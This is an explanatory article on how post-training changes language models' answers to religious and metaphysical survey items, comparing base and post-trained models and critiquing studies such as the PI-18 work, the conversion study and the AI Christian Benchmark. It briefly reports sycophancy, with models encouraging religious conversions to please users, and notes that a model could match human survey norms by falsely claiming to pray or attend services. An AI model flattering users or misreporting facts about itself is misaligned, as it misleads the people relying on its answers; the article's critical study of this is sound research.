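# Measuring how post-training shifts language models' answers on religious and metaphysical questions

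## Background: post-training, belief surveys and the question being asked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build the models behind their chatbots in two steps. They first train a model to predict the text in a very large collection of human writing. They then train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen material until it answers questions and follows instructions as an assistant. All of this later training is called post-training.

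Post-training is meant to change the form of a model's replies. It may also change their content on matters the developers had no particular plans for, such as whether there is a God, an afterlife or anything supernatural, which beings have minds, and whether the universe is indifferent to us. Researchers have begun to test this by giving models surveys that psychologists and sociologists wrote for people, and comparing each model's answers before and after post-training. This comparison is easy to get wrong. The direct evidence is thin, and comes mostly from two 2026 studies of a handful of models that anyone can download.

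### From predicting text to answering as an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the developers take an existing passage, let the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token the writer actually used gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity they push down is

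$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If the probability was one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. The formula is the same whether or not the text is true, so a model gets the lowest loss by matching its predictions to each kind of text, whether a sermon, an atheist's blog or a vampire novel.

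The program produces text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the end and repeating. A model with this training but no training as an assistant is called a base model.

If someone types "Do you believe in God?" into a base model, the model continues the text as the writer of some document might. The continuation could be dialogue from a novel, a forum post by someone who left the church, or a row of tick-boxes, since such questions often appear in questionnaires. A second run may produce something entirely different.

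A post-trained model receives the same words as a message from a user and replies as an assistant. It might say that, as an AI, it has no religious beliefs, and then go through the main arguments. If the user insists on a yes or a no, it might pick one. These replies are invented, but they are typical of the two kinds of model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) discusses one account of the difference, in which the base model has learned a range of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

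Developers post-train models in different ways. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a family of downloadable models, and its 70-billion-parameter version is one of the few models that have been compared before and after post-training. According to Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Meta combined supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation. Many developers add reinforcement learning. The data for each stage look quite different, so a made-up example of each may help.

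For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good replies. A prompt might be "Explain Ramadan to a ten-year-old", and the reply a short paragraph about a month in which many Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. The model still learns to predict the next token, usually with only the reply's tokens counting towards the loss, but every example is now an assistant's answer to a user.

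Preference optimisation starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt. The prompt might be "My grandmother died last week. Is she in heaven?" One reply states that there is no evidence for heaven. The other offers condolences, mentions that many traditions teach a life after death, and asks what the grandmother believed. A rater marks the second reply as better. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before this training.

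Developers can also use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate program that scores replies. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several replies to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the language model further on the best ones. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, and training makes those with high scores more probable. The scores may come from a reward model or from a simple check against a known answer. For the prompt "What is 17 times 24?", the data need only contain the answer, 408.

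The grandmother example shows why a shift in a model's answers is hard to explain. The rater may have liked the second reply because it was kind, because it was longer, or because it took no side on heaven, but the developers train on the same mark in each case. Post-training could therefore change a model's answers about the afterlife even if no one wrote down a view of the afterlife for it to learn. A developer could also have intended the change, and a difference in survey scores is compatible with either explanation.

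### Items, scales and human norms

Psychologists call a survey an instrument when its questions, answer options and scoring rules are fixed, and they call each question an item. An item on religion could be the statement "There is life after death", with six options from "strongly disagree" (scored 0) to "strongly agree" (scored 5).

One item makes a shaky measure, because a respondent may stumble over its wording. Researchers therefore write several items on one theme and combine their scores into a scale. (Confusingly, people also call the row of six options a "six-point scale".) The instrument that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave to a matched pair of models, meaning a base model and a post-trained model made from the same weights, is the Primals Inventory, or PI-18. It measures what its designers call primal world beliefs, very general views of what sort of place the world is, with eighteen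 items and four scales:

- Safe, from 6 items: the world is safe and cooperative, as opposed to dangerous and cut-throat.
- Enticing, from 7 items: the world is abundant and worth exploring, as opposed to dull.
- Alive, from 5 items: the world is animate and has intentions, as opposed to mechanical and indifferent.
- Good, from 15 items: an overall score that reuses all the Safe and Enticing items and two of the Alive items.

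Because of that overlap, a model whose score shifts on Safe will tend to shift on Good as well, so the two results are not independent evidence. The Alive scale is the most relevant to religion and metaphysics, though a person could agree that the world is animate without having a god in mind.

A score of 2.3 on one of these scales is hard to interpret without a human norm, which is the mean and spread of scores from a sample of people who answered the same items. The PI-18 sample is 5,171 adults. If their mean on a scale were 3.0 and their standard deviation 0.7 (numbers chosen for the example), a respondent at 2.3 would be one standard deviation below the mean, and about 16% of the sample would score lower if the distribution were bell-shaped. A norm describes only the people in the sample, which matters a good deal for religion because averages differ so much between countries.

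Some instruments have no human sample to serve as a norm, including a 42-question survey that Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used. The survey covers 119 possible positions and is built on a scheme by the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera. Its topics include deity, the purpose of life, whether nature is conscious and what reality consists of, so it is much closer to religion than the PI-18. Researchers can use it to compare models with each other, but not to place a model among people.

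### Expressed positions

When a person ticks "strongly agree" next to "There is life after death", we normally conclude that the person believes it. That conclusion is open to dispute for a language model, so we can refer instead to the model's expressed position, meaning whatever its answers endorse under stated conditions. The term does not imply that the model believes anything.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that a model has a "belief" to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They note that one may prefer the philosopher David Chalmers's word "quasi-beliefs". This usage is reasonable, and it leaves open whether models are conscious or have real convictions. But a questionnaire alone cannot show that a model has a belief in this sense. To learn whether an answer about the afterlife predicts anything, a researcher has to look at other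 behaviour, such as the advice the model gives to someone who is dying or the way it summarises a debate between a believer and a sceptic.

With a base model, it is also unclear whose belief the answers would express. If the model continues a question about God with a yes in 60 runs out of 100 and a no in the other 40, the result is probably better described as "writers in documents that begin this way say yes more often than no" than as "the model believes in God with 60 per cent confidence". The expressed position is 60 out of 100 whichever description is right.

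The words "under stated conditions" are needed because a model's answers depend on the context. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models each item separately, with no earlier conversation. In one condition, they placed a 171-word text on contemplative ideas, such as mindfulness and boundless care, before the item. Scores on Safe and Alive rose on average across the models, although the weights had not changed. Anyone reporting a model's position on whether the world is alive therefore has to say which set-up produced it.

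### Three questions that one survey can serve

Researchers can use the same survey to find out three different things, and it is easy to run them together:

- How does a released model answer?
- How far are its answers from people's answers?
- What did post-training change?

A researcher needs only the released model to find out how it answers. *The Economist*, for example, gave the World Values Survey, which covers social and cultural values, to 25 leading models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues mention this analysis as a forerunner of their own.

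Measuring how far models' answers are from people's also requires human data. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that eight released models scored, as a group, below the human mean on all four PI-18 scales, with the largest gap on Alive. The human data in such a comparison need not measure people's own convictions. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a project by researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, who collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 US adults of whether they expected religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions. The researchers also evaluated 27 models on 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and addiction. The results help show whether chatbots leave religion out where users would expect it, but a model can leave God out of its advice on grief without taking any position on whether God exists.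 Testing released models also cannot show when in training the habit arose.

What post-training changed is a separate matter, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. Let $H$ be the human mean on some scale, $B$ the score of a base model and $P$ the score of the post-trained model made from it. Then

$$P - H = (P - B) + (B - H)$$

The gap between a released model's answers and people's is the gap the base model already had plus the shift from post-training. Suppose the human mean is 3.0. One developer's base model scores 3.1 and its post-trained model 2.2, while another developer's base model scores 2.1 and its post-trained model also 2.2. Testing only the released models would show the same gap of −0.8 for both. Post-training moved the first model by −0.9, slightly more than the whole gap, but moved the second by only 0.1, toward the human mean. Post-training could also move a model from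 2.1 to exactly 3.0, a large shift that would leave no gap between the released model and the human mean.

Most published surveys of chatbots report $P$, and often $P - H$. Measuring the effect of post-training, $P - B$, also requires the base model's score. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had both base and post-trained scores for one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and the post-trained model scored below it on all three. They had no base scores for the eight released models, so they could not measure $P - B$ for those. They suggest that post-training is behind the bleak outlook of those eight as well, which may well be correct but is an inference from one pair to models from other companies.

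Even when both models are available, the accuracy of $P - B$ as a measure of post-training's effect depends on how closely the two ways of asking match. The base model continues documents while the post-trained model answers messages, so a difference in scores can come from how the question is asked.

### Religious questions put to ChatGPT

Nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot is talking to a post-trained model, and religion is a common topic. OpenAI counted about 70 million requests about religion a week to ChatGPT, as reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). The analysis became public in October 2026 and covers the twelve months to September. About 22 million of the weekly requests concerned studying religious texts, and another 16 million concerned practices and holidays. A similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.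 A lean in the model's own answers would probably matter most for this last group, since a model can explain a verse without endorsing it.

The total depends on which requests OpenAI's classification detects. Requests about Islam made up 45 per cent, Christianity 34, Hinduism 4, Judaism 2 and Buddhism 1. If these shares do not overlap, about one request in seven is about none of the five. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* how the company recognises and counts requests about smaller faiths, and found no answer in its report.

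Request counts are evidence of exposure, but they do not show whether anyone's views changed. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* quotes OpenAI's interpretation that people use AI "to deepen their understanding of their faith, not to replace it", which the counts cannot establish either. OpenAI also wrote, as quoted in The Christian Post, that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". A company with that aim has a reason to train its models to give balanced replies. Such models may or may not give neutral answers when a survey makes them choose among fixed options, so researchers have to measure this. Outsiders cannot measure what post-training changed in ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not publish the base models behind it.

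## Choosing which models to compare

Most of OpenAI's large competitors also don't release their base models. Researchers interested in religion have therefore mostly tested the released chatbots, and some have drawn conclusions about post-training from the results. Whether those conclusions follow depends on which models they compared. There are six possible comparisons, and each leaves open some explanation other than post-training.

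### Six possible comparisons

The easiest option is to compare a released model's answers with people's. If Americans tend to believe in an afterlife and a chatbot's answers lean against it, the comparison is useful because it shows that users are getting a different view from their neighbours'. But the base model may already have leaned the same way, and the gap might disappear with a different sample of people, such as Swedes.

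A researcher can also compare released models with each other. With $B$ for a base model's score, $P$ for the score after post-training, and subscripts for two developers, the difference between their chatbots is

$$P_1 - P_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + [(P_1 - B_1) - (P_2 - B_2)]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the base models, and the second is the difference between the two post-training shifts. A gap of two points on an afterlife item could come entirely from either. A shift that both developers produce cancels out, so if every company's post-training lowers agreement with "There is life after death" by one point, comparing their chatbots will not reveal it. A company may also give its chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, or let it search the web, and either can change an answer about God.

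A matched pair, such as the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B, removes most of these problems. But the two models still have to be questioned differently, and it is somewhat unclear what the shift consists of. For instance, post-training might make a model less willing to endorse any strongly worded statement, which would lower its score on a religious scale but have little to do with religion. Some developers also mix question-and-answer text into the last part of pretraining, so a "base" model may already have some assistant habits, in which case the comparison will understate the total shift.

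Researchers can instead alter one post-trained model internally, for example by suppressing the activity associated with refusing requests, and ask it the same questions again. They have done this with questions about God and the supernatural. If the answers change, the suppressed activity was contributing to the finished model's answers. But that activity may have existed before post-training, and the edit may also have affected other things in the model.

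Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. By comparing them, a researcher can find the stage at which an answer changes, such as supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation. The comparison does not identify which training examples caused the change, and the effect of a later stage can depend on preferences the model learned in an earlier one, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out. A change in answers also does not mean that the stage created something new in the model. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), internal directions that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and researchers can still use them to steer the post-trained model.

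Controlled retraining gives the best causal evidence. Researchers train several copies of a model and change one part of the training, so any difference in the results must come from that change or from chance. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), for example, models learned compassion for animals late in pretraining. Further training on helpfulness weakened that compassion, while training on coding preserved it. Because retraining is expensive, the models are usually small. The researchers also choose the data themselves, so the results show what such data can do, but not whether any company's data had that effect.

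### What studies of released models have found

*The Economist*'s 2026 test of 25 models mainly compares them with people, using the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 100 countries since 1981. Researchers use some of the survey's questions to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (personal freedom). According to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length, most models fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the chart with the Western liberal democracies, and were generally further out than those countries. xAI's Grok scored high on personal freedom but was more traditional than nearly every country.

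The usual version of the traditional–secular axis combines the importance of God with national pride, respect for authority and similar matters, so a model's place on it is only a rough guide to its answers on religion. The comparison also doesn't establish why the models answer as they do. The blogger concludes that they lean left because people with liberal views train them. *The Economist* suggests training text as one source of a model's values and gives the example of Talkie, a model whose developers used only text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rate God as extremely important and favour law and order more than those of any frontier model in the test. Evidently the choice of text can make a large difference, although the leading models don't differ this much from one another in the age of their training text.

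In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), Israelsen, Carty and colleagues compared released models with each other. They told each of 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion their entire life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 religious categories, including atheist and agnostic, gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible conversions and 3,640 replies in all. GPT-5.4 rated every reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also rated 28 of the replies, and their consensus agreed well with GPT-5.4's ratings (intraclass correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

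The design includes every conversion in both directions, so a model that urges caution about all conversions treats religions alike, as does one that encourages them all. None of the 20 models did either. On average, they were more encouraging about joining than leaving the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths, and more encouraging about leaving than joining Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided.

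Israelsen and colleagues then divided up the variance in the scores:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Religion the user would join | 17.9% |
| Religion the user would leave | 12.3% |
| Which model answered | 14.8% |
| Models treating particular religions differently | 21.1% |
| Remainder | 34.0% |

The two religion rows add up to the 30.2% that the authors report for religion pairs. The two model rows add up to about 36%. The authors argue that an effect this large "seems unlikely to have emerged from raw pre-training data alone", so they suppose that post-training plays a crucial role.

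They may be right, but the percentages do not support it. The 14.8% measures how encouraging each model is about conversions in general. Anthropic's models were discouraging on average and all the others were encouraging. The paper links this pattern to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. That habit could well come from post-training, but it is not a view about religion. The 21.1% is more relevant because it covers cases like Buddhism, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured. But "which model answered" includes every difference between the models, such as pretraining text and size, and the analysis cannot separate these from post-training.

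The part the models have in common is just as ambiguous. Nearly all of them discouraged becoming a Jehovah's Witness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about failed prophecies and the organisation's control over its members. Such warnings could come from former members' writings in the pretraining text, or from post-training that teaches models to be careful about coercive groups. If several companies do this kind of post-training, its effect will be counted in the 30.2% for religion. So the share for models, whether large or small, is not evidence about whether post-training matters.

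In the companion study mentioned earlier, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion unprompted in everyday advice. They asked questions such as "How to practice forgiveness?" and counted any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, about 8% of the models' answers contained one. Axios reports that, depending on the topic, the Americans in the survey expected religion in 45 to 59% of cases, while models mentioned it in 5 to 16%. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, introduced in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), is behind both studies.

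The way the researchers built the test partly explains the size of this gap. They began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where models and people differed most, so the average gap must be larger on the final set than on the original one. The survey also asked people what they would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which is not quite what they would expect from a chatbot. The scoring looks strict in places too, since one published example of an answer without religion suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The finding that models seldom mention religion probably still holds, because 8% is very low, but the size of the gap between models and people's expectations is less certain.

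Wingate and colleagues make more careful claims about causes than the conversion study does. They write that differences between models may reflect training data, alignment, prompts or evaluation patterns. They also read OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on how their models should behave, found almost no mention of religion, and suggest that the omission was unplanned. Grok 4.20 was again an outlier, this time for mentioning religion more often. The first explanation they consider for this is pretraining text from the social network X, whereas the conversion study, by an overlapping team, attributed differences between models to post-training.

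An older study made the same kind of comparison as Israelsen and colleagues but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo and a range of small open models from 2023 and 2024, expecting to find them secular. They used the Pew Research Center's religious typology, whose 16 questions sort Americans into seven groups from "Sunday Stalwarts" to "Solidly Secular". Most models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one as Solidly Secular. On a second questionnaire, with 133 statements, models tended to be religious or neutral. Liu and colleagues attributed the results to the pretraining text, which they inferred must contain a good deal of religious material.

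These models are long out of date, but three of them allow a better comparison, which the paper does not make. Vicuna, Tulu 2 and LongChat 1.5 are all further-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2, yet the typology put the first two among the "Religion Resisters" and LongChat among the "Relaxed Religious". Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because all three models share it. Later training might explain it, but so might noise, since a handful of changed answers out of 16 could move a model from one group to another.

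### The argument from shared data

Some people think base models are unnecessary for this comparison, because if all companies start from much the same thing, any difference between their chatbots must come from what they did next. The *AI Christian Benchmark*, published by the American evangelical organisation The Gospel Coalition, makes this argument most fully. The organisation put seven questions that people often google, such as "Does God exist?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", to seven chatbots, and seven Christian scholars graded the replies by hand. A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Christianity of the Nicene Creed. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity scored highest, with 64 each, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), GPT-4o (59), Grok 4 (52), Claude 4 Sonnet (50) and a version of Llama (40).

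The reasoning from these scores goes roughly like this:

1. The chatbots use nearly the same technology.
2. Their developers trained them on nearly the same text.
3. Models with the same technology and the same text should give nearly the same answers, unless someone intervenes.
4. The chatbots' answers about Christianity differ widely.
5. The only intervention that differs between companies is the work of their alignment teams, the staff who shape how a model behaves.
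6. Therefore the alignment teams caused the differences.

Graham (2025), in the summary of the *AI Christian Benchmark*, writes that "there is no other theory" that accounts for such divergent results.

There are several other possible explanations for the differences, some of which come from the benchmark itself. Perplexity is an answer engine that searches the web and chooses among several companies' models. Grok often cites X and Reddit. Llama's replies were about a third as long as the others', which left less room for the content the graders were looking for. By June 2026 the organisers had broadened their own explanation. G20 Interfaith's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) attributes the differences, in its slides, to alignment protocols, citation preferences and model weights. A model's weights reflect both pretraining and post-training, so premise 5 no longer holds.

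The evidence about alignment practices is also indirect. The Gospel Coalition took its descriptions of these practices from papers on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2, not on the models it tested. It suggests that DeepSeek did well because humans were less involved in religious prompts, but it also wonders whether Chinese censorship lowered DeepSeek's scores on God's existence and the Bible. Such censorship would be human involvement in religious prompts.

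Premise 2 matters most because the rest of the argument depends on it. Nobody outside the companies can check it for the large commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects companies disclose least about. Open models are only somewhat easier to check. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 base-model releases. Of the 27 whose developers published weights but little else, none described the mix of subject areas in its training data fully enough to meet the audit's standard.

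Developers draw on common sources, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but they filter it differently, and the resulting datasets can share little text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measures this overlap between public web collections. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion. If one company's filter removed more sermons than another's, their base models could easily answer religious questions differently.

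The problem with premise 3 is that even small differences in pretraining text can survive identical post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short moral reflections that made up about half a per cent of the pretraining text, and the resulting assistants ranked values such as truthfulness and learning quite differently from assistants trained without them. The researchers wrote the reflections to have this effect, so ordinary differences in web text would presumably have a smaller one.

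### A better version of the argument

I think anyone defending the Gospel Coalition's conclusion should replace "the same text" with "text with much the same mix of opinions".

The best support for this comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025). It covers three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their developers had used different datasets. The datasets turned out to be politically similar. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in each, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data, and the balance of opinion on eight policy issues was very similar across datasets. If religious opinion follows the same pattern, base models from different companies may start out close together, which would make post-training a good candidate to explain the differences between chatbots.

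In the same study, Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.88) between the stances in the training data and those of the models, and most of the base models already showed it. So a lean that all chatbots share could easily come from pretraining rather than post-training, even if their disagreements do not. These findings concern politics, and nobody has done the equivalent count for religious text.

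Defenders can also point to the Gospel Coalition's finding that several chatbots opened most of their answers to a given question with the same words. When asked whether God exists, Llama mostly replied that this was a deeply personal and philosophical question with no definitive answer. A base model would be unlikely to do this so regularly, because it continues a document differently each time. The repetition is reasonable evidence that post-training shaped the form of these answers. It doesn't show that companies inserted the sentences on purpose, as the Gospel Coalition infers, since training on preferred replies can make a model settle on a few safe openings without anyone having written them. Graders who are looking for the Nicene Creed will also give lower scores to replies that start by declining to take sides.

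So post-training probably does explain part of the spread in the benchmark, but we can't tell from the scores how large that part is, or whether an alignment team made a decision about Christianity. We could learn more from the top scorer, which The Gospel Coalition's endnotes identify as DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made it by training Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B base model on replies from its own, much larger R1. The base model and Alibaba's own post-trained version are both public. Putting the seven questions to all three models would show how each company's post-training changed the same base model's answers, without any assumption about shared data.

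### Base models that outsiders cannot get

That test is possible only because Alibaba published the base model. Of the 20 models in the conversion study, 11 are versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and their developers have not released the base model for any of them. Researchers can compare these 11 only with people or with other chatbots.

The more informative designs need more than a base model. Checkpoint studies need the intermediate copies, and tracing a shift to particular examples requires the post-training data. Of the three families that Ceron and colleagues examined, only Olmo 3 came with both. Pythia has no post-trained version, and Falcon 2's was trained with images. In Islam and Zaman's audit, 14 of the 41 releases offered substantial access to training code and data, but none of those 14 is a model that large numbers of people talk to.

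Researchers therefore have to choose between a sound comparison on a model with few users and a weak comparison on a model with hundreds of millions of users. Applying a result from the less-used model to the widely used one requires assuming that the companies post-train their models in similar ways, which outsiders cannot check either.

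## Adapting human belief surveys for base and post-trained models

Researchers with a matched pair of base and post-trained models need questions that both can answer. Existing studies borrow human surveys, which saves work and often provides human answers for comparison. But those surveys were written for respondents with parents, a home town and perhaps a church, none of which a model has. It is also hard to give the two models a question in the same form, so part of any difference between their answers may come from the form.

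### Six instruments

The table gives one item from each of six instruments that cover religion, the supernatural or the nature of the world.

| Instrument | Sample item | Answer options | Human norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (GSS) | "Do you believe there is life after death?" | Yes or no | About 80% of Americans say yes |
| World Values Survey | "Do you believe in Hell?" | Yes or no | A different figure for each country |
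| YouGov supernatural battery | "Do you think ghosts do or do not exist?" | Four, from "definitely does not exist" to "definitely does exist" | None published with the model results |
| Anthropomorphism questionnaire (IDAQ) | "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" | 0 to 10 | 2.36 for plants, oceans, wind and the like |
| Primals Inventory (PI-18) | "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose." | Six, scored 0 to 5 | 3.01 on the Alive scale |
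| Worldview survey (42 questions) | "What is the nature of the universe?" | Spiritualism or materialism | None |

The GSS is a long-running survey of American adults. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, put its questions, along with the YouGov battery and the IDAQ, to three small post-trained models from Meta and Google. They report human averages for the GSS on a scale from −1 to +1. If a share $p$ of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the average is

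$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

The average for life after death is +0.61, so $p$ is about 0.80. The average for belief in God is +0.58, but we can't turn it into a percentage this way because the question has more than two options.

The GSS has several questions about God that are easy to mix up. In one, respondents choose among statements that run from not believing in God to knowing that God exists. In another, they choose among four statements about whether they believe now and whether they used to. Kim and colleagues describe their main God item as the first kind, scored from 1 to 6. But the prompt they print has the four options of the second kind, and their supplement converts these to a scale from 0 to 10. Readers need to know which scale applies, because a mean of 4.6 would be fairly strong belief on the 1-to-6 scale and slightly below the middle on the 0-to-10 scale.

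The World Values Survey has yes-or-no questions about God, life after death, hell and heaven, and a question on how important God is in the respondent's life, rated from 1 to 10. Researchers who use the survey as a human baseline have to decide whose answers to compare with the model's. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), compared a model with one country at a time. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) used data from 66 countries and, for religious groups, took each denomination's worldwide average.

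The YouGov battery covers 13 things: five beings (ghosts, vampires, werewolves, witches and the Loch Ness monster), three practices (reiki, crystal healing and hypnotism), and telepathy, magic, astrology, karma and contact with the dead. Kim and colleagues score the four options 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one place and 0, 1, 3 and 4 in another, so readers have to check which scale a number belongs to. A total over all 13 is also hard to interpret. Hypnotism and reiki exist in the sense that people practise them, whatever their effects. The unmodified models rated these two highest and may have been answering in that sense. Karma is a central teaching for Hindus and Buddhists, so it probably doesn't belong on a list with werewolves. Kim and colleagues also report each item separately, so readers don't have to rely on the total.

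The IDAQ, or Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, measures how readily people attribute minds to things that aren't human. Psychologists have linked this tendency to spiritual and supernatural belief, and whether the ocean is conscious is a metaphysical question anyway. Kim and colleagues used 15 of the original items, on technology, animals and the rest of nature, and added three on chatbots and three on humans. They also have answers from 500 US residents, who belonged to an opt-in online panel:

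| Items about | Human mean (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 |
| The rest of nature | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.86 |

The panel did not answer the items about humans, so those items have no human norm. Neither do the five questions Kim and colleagues wrote about the model itself, such as whether it has a soul. The panel took the survey in May and June 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, so the chatbot figure may well be out of date.

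For the PI-18, Lopez-Sola and colleagues use means of 3.35 (SD 0.73) on Good, 2.88 (SD 0.91) on Safe, 3.83 (SD 0.77) on Enticing and 3.01 (SD 1.15) on Alive. People differ most on Alive, so a one-point drop is about 0.9 standard deviations there but 1.3 on Enticing. The sample consists of volunteers, most of them English-speaking Americans.

The worldview survey has the most direct question about God. The options are that a divine being is an impersonal force, that it is a personal being or beings, that its existence is unknown and perhaps unknowable, or that it does not exist. Other questions concern whether the universe has a purpose and whether prayer or magic can change anything, but none concerns life after death. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave this survey only to released models, not to the base version of Llama, so their before-and-after comparison covers only the PI-18.

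### Questions that assume a life history

One of the four answers to a GSS question about God is "I believe in God now, but I didn't used to". A person who chooses it reports both a present belief and a past change of mind. A language model has no childhood faith to lose or regain, so only the part about present belief can be informative.

The scoring makes this worse. On the 0-to-10 version of the scale, the options score as follows:

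- doesn't believe and never has: 0
- doesn't believe but used to: 3.33
- believes but didn't use to: 6.67
- believes and always has: 10

A convert therefore scores 3.33 points below a lifelong believer and 3.33 points above someone who has lost their faith. If a base model picks "always have" in every run and its post-trained version always picks "didn't used to", the score falls by a third of the scale, even though both models always choose an option that affirms belief in God. Adding up the shares of the two believing options would avoid this problem.

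Other items concern things the respondent has done. Kim and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort GSS questions by type and kept only those it labelled as opinions. Some labels were evidently wrong, because by my count eight of the 42 questions they group under religion are about actions, events or possessions, such as whether the respondent had a bar or bat mitzvah, attended services at the age of 11 or 12, or keeps a religious object at home.

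This is a problem because Kim and colleagues measure success by how close a model's answers come to the human distribution. Many Americans pray and go to church, so a model can move closer to them by falsely reporting that it does too. That is hardly evidence about whether it endorses the claim that God exists. Only about a dozen of the 42 questions concern God, scripture or the supernatural. Several of the others are about free speech, such as whether a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States should be allowed to speak in public. A researcher studying metaphysical positions should therefore use the relevant dozen instead of the average for the whole group.

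In the PI-18 the problem is less obvious. Two of the five Alive items are about the respondent personally. One is "The universe needs me for something important", and the other is about events seeming to happen in order to help "me". Imagine a model that scores 3 on all five items, close to the human mean. Post-training then teaches it to describe itself as a computer program with no personal stake in events. It now strongly disagrees with the two personal items, which gives them a score of 0, and answers the other three as before. The new scale score is

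$$\frac{0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3}{5} = 1.8$$

This is a drop of 1.2 points, slightly more than one human standard deviation, even though the model's answers about whether events have a purpose haven't changed. One can check whether this happened to any real model by looking at the five items separately.

"How important is God in your life?" has the same weakness. The lowest rating from a model could mean either that God doesn't exist or that the question doesn't apply to a machine. Researchers have nevertheless put such questions to models unchanged. In 2022, for example, Johnson asked Google's PaLM, "How important is religion in your life?"

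Researchers can fix these items by rewriting them. "The universe needs me" can become "The universe needs each of us", and the question about God's importance can become a plain statement that God exists. The human norm applies only to the original wording, but measuring what post-training changed doesn't require a norm, because the shift $P - B$ involves only the two models. I think it makes sense to run both versions, using the original items to compare the models with people and the rewritten ones to compare the models with each other.

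### Gods and afterlives the questions leave out

Most of the items about God assume there is at most one. A GSS statement reads "There is a God who concerns Himself with every human being personally." A Hindu who worships several gods, a Buddhist, a deist and an atheist might all disagree with it for different reasons.

Some surveys use broader categories. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks about "God or a universal spirit", and the worldview survey's option for theism allows for several beings. The worldview survey also uses the label "deism" for belief in an impersonal force, though the historical deists mostly believed in a creator who set the world going and then left it alone. A model could choose this option because its answers lean towards the Tao or Spinoza's God, which most people wouldn't call deism.

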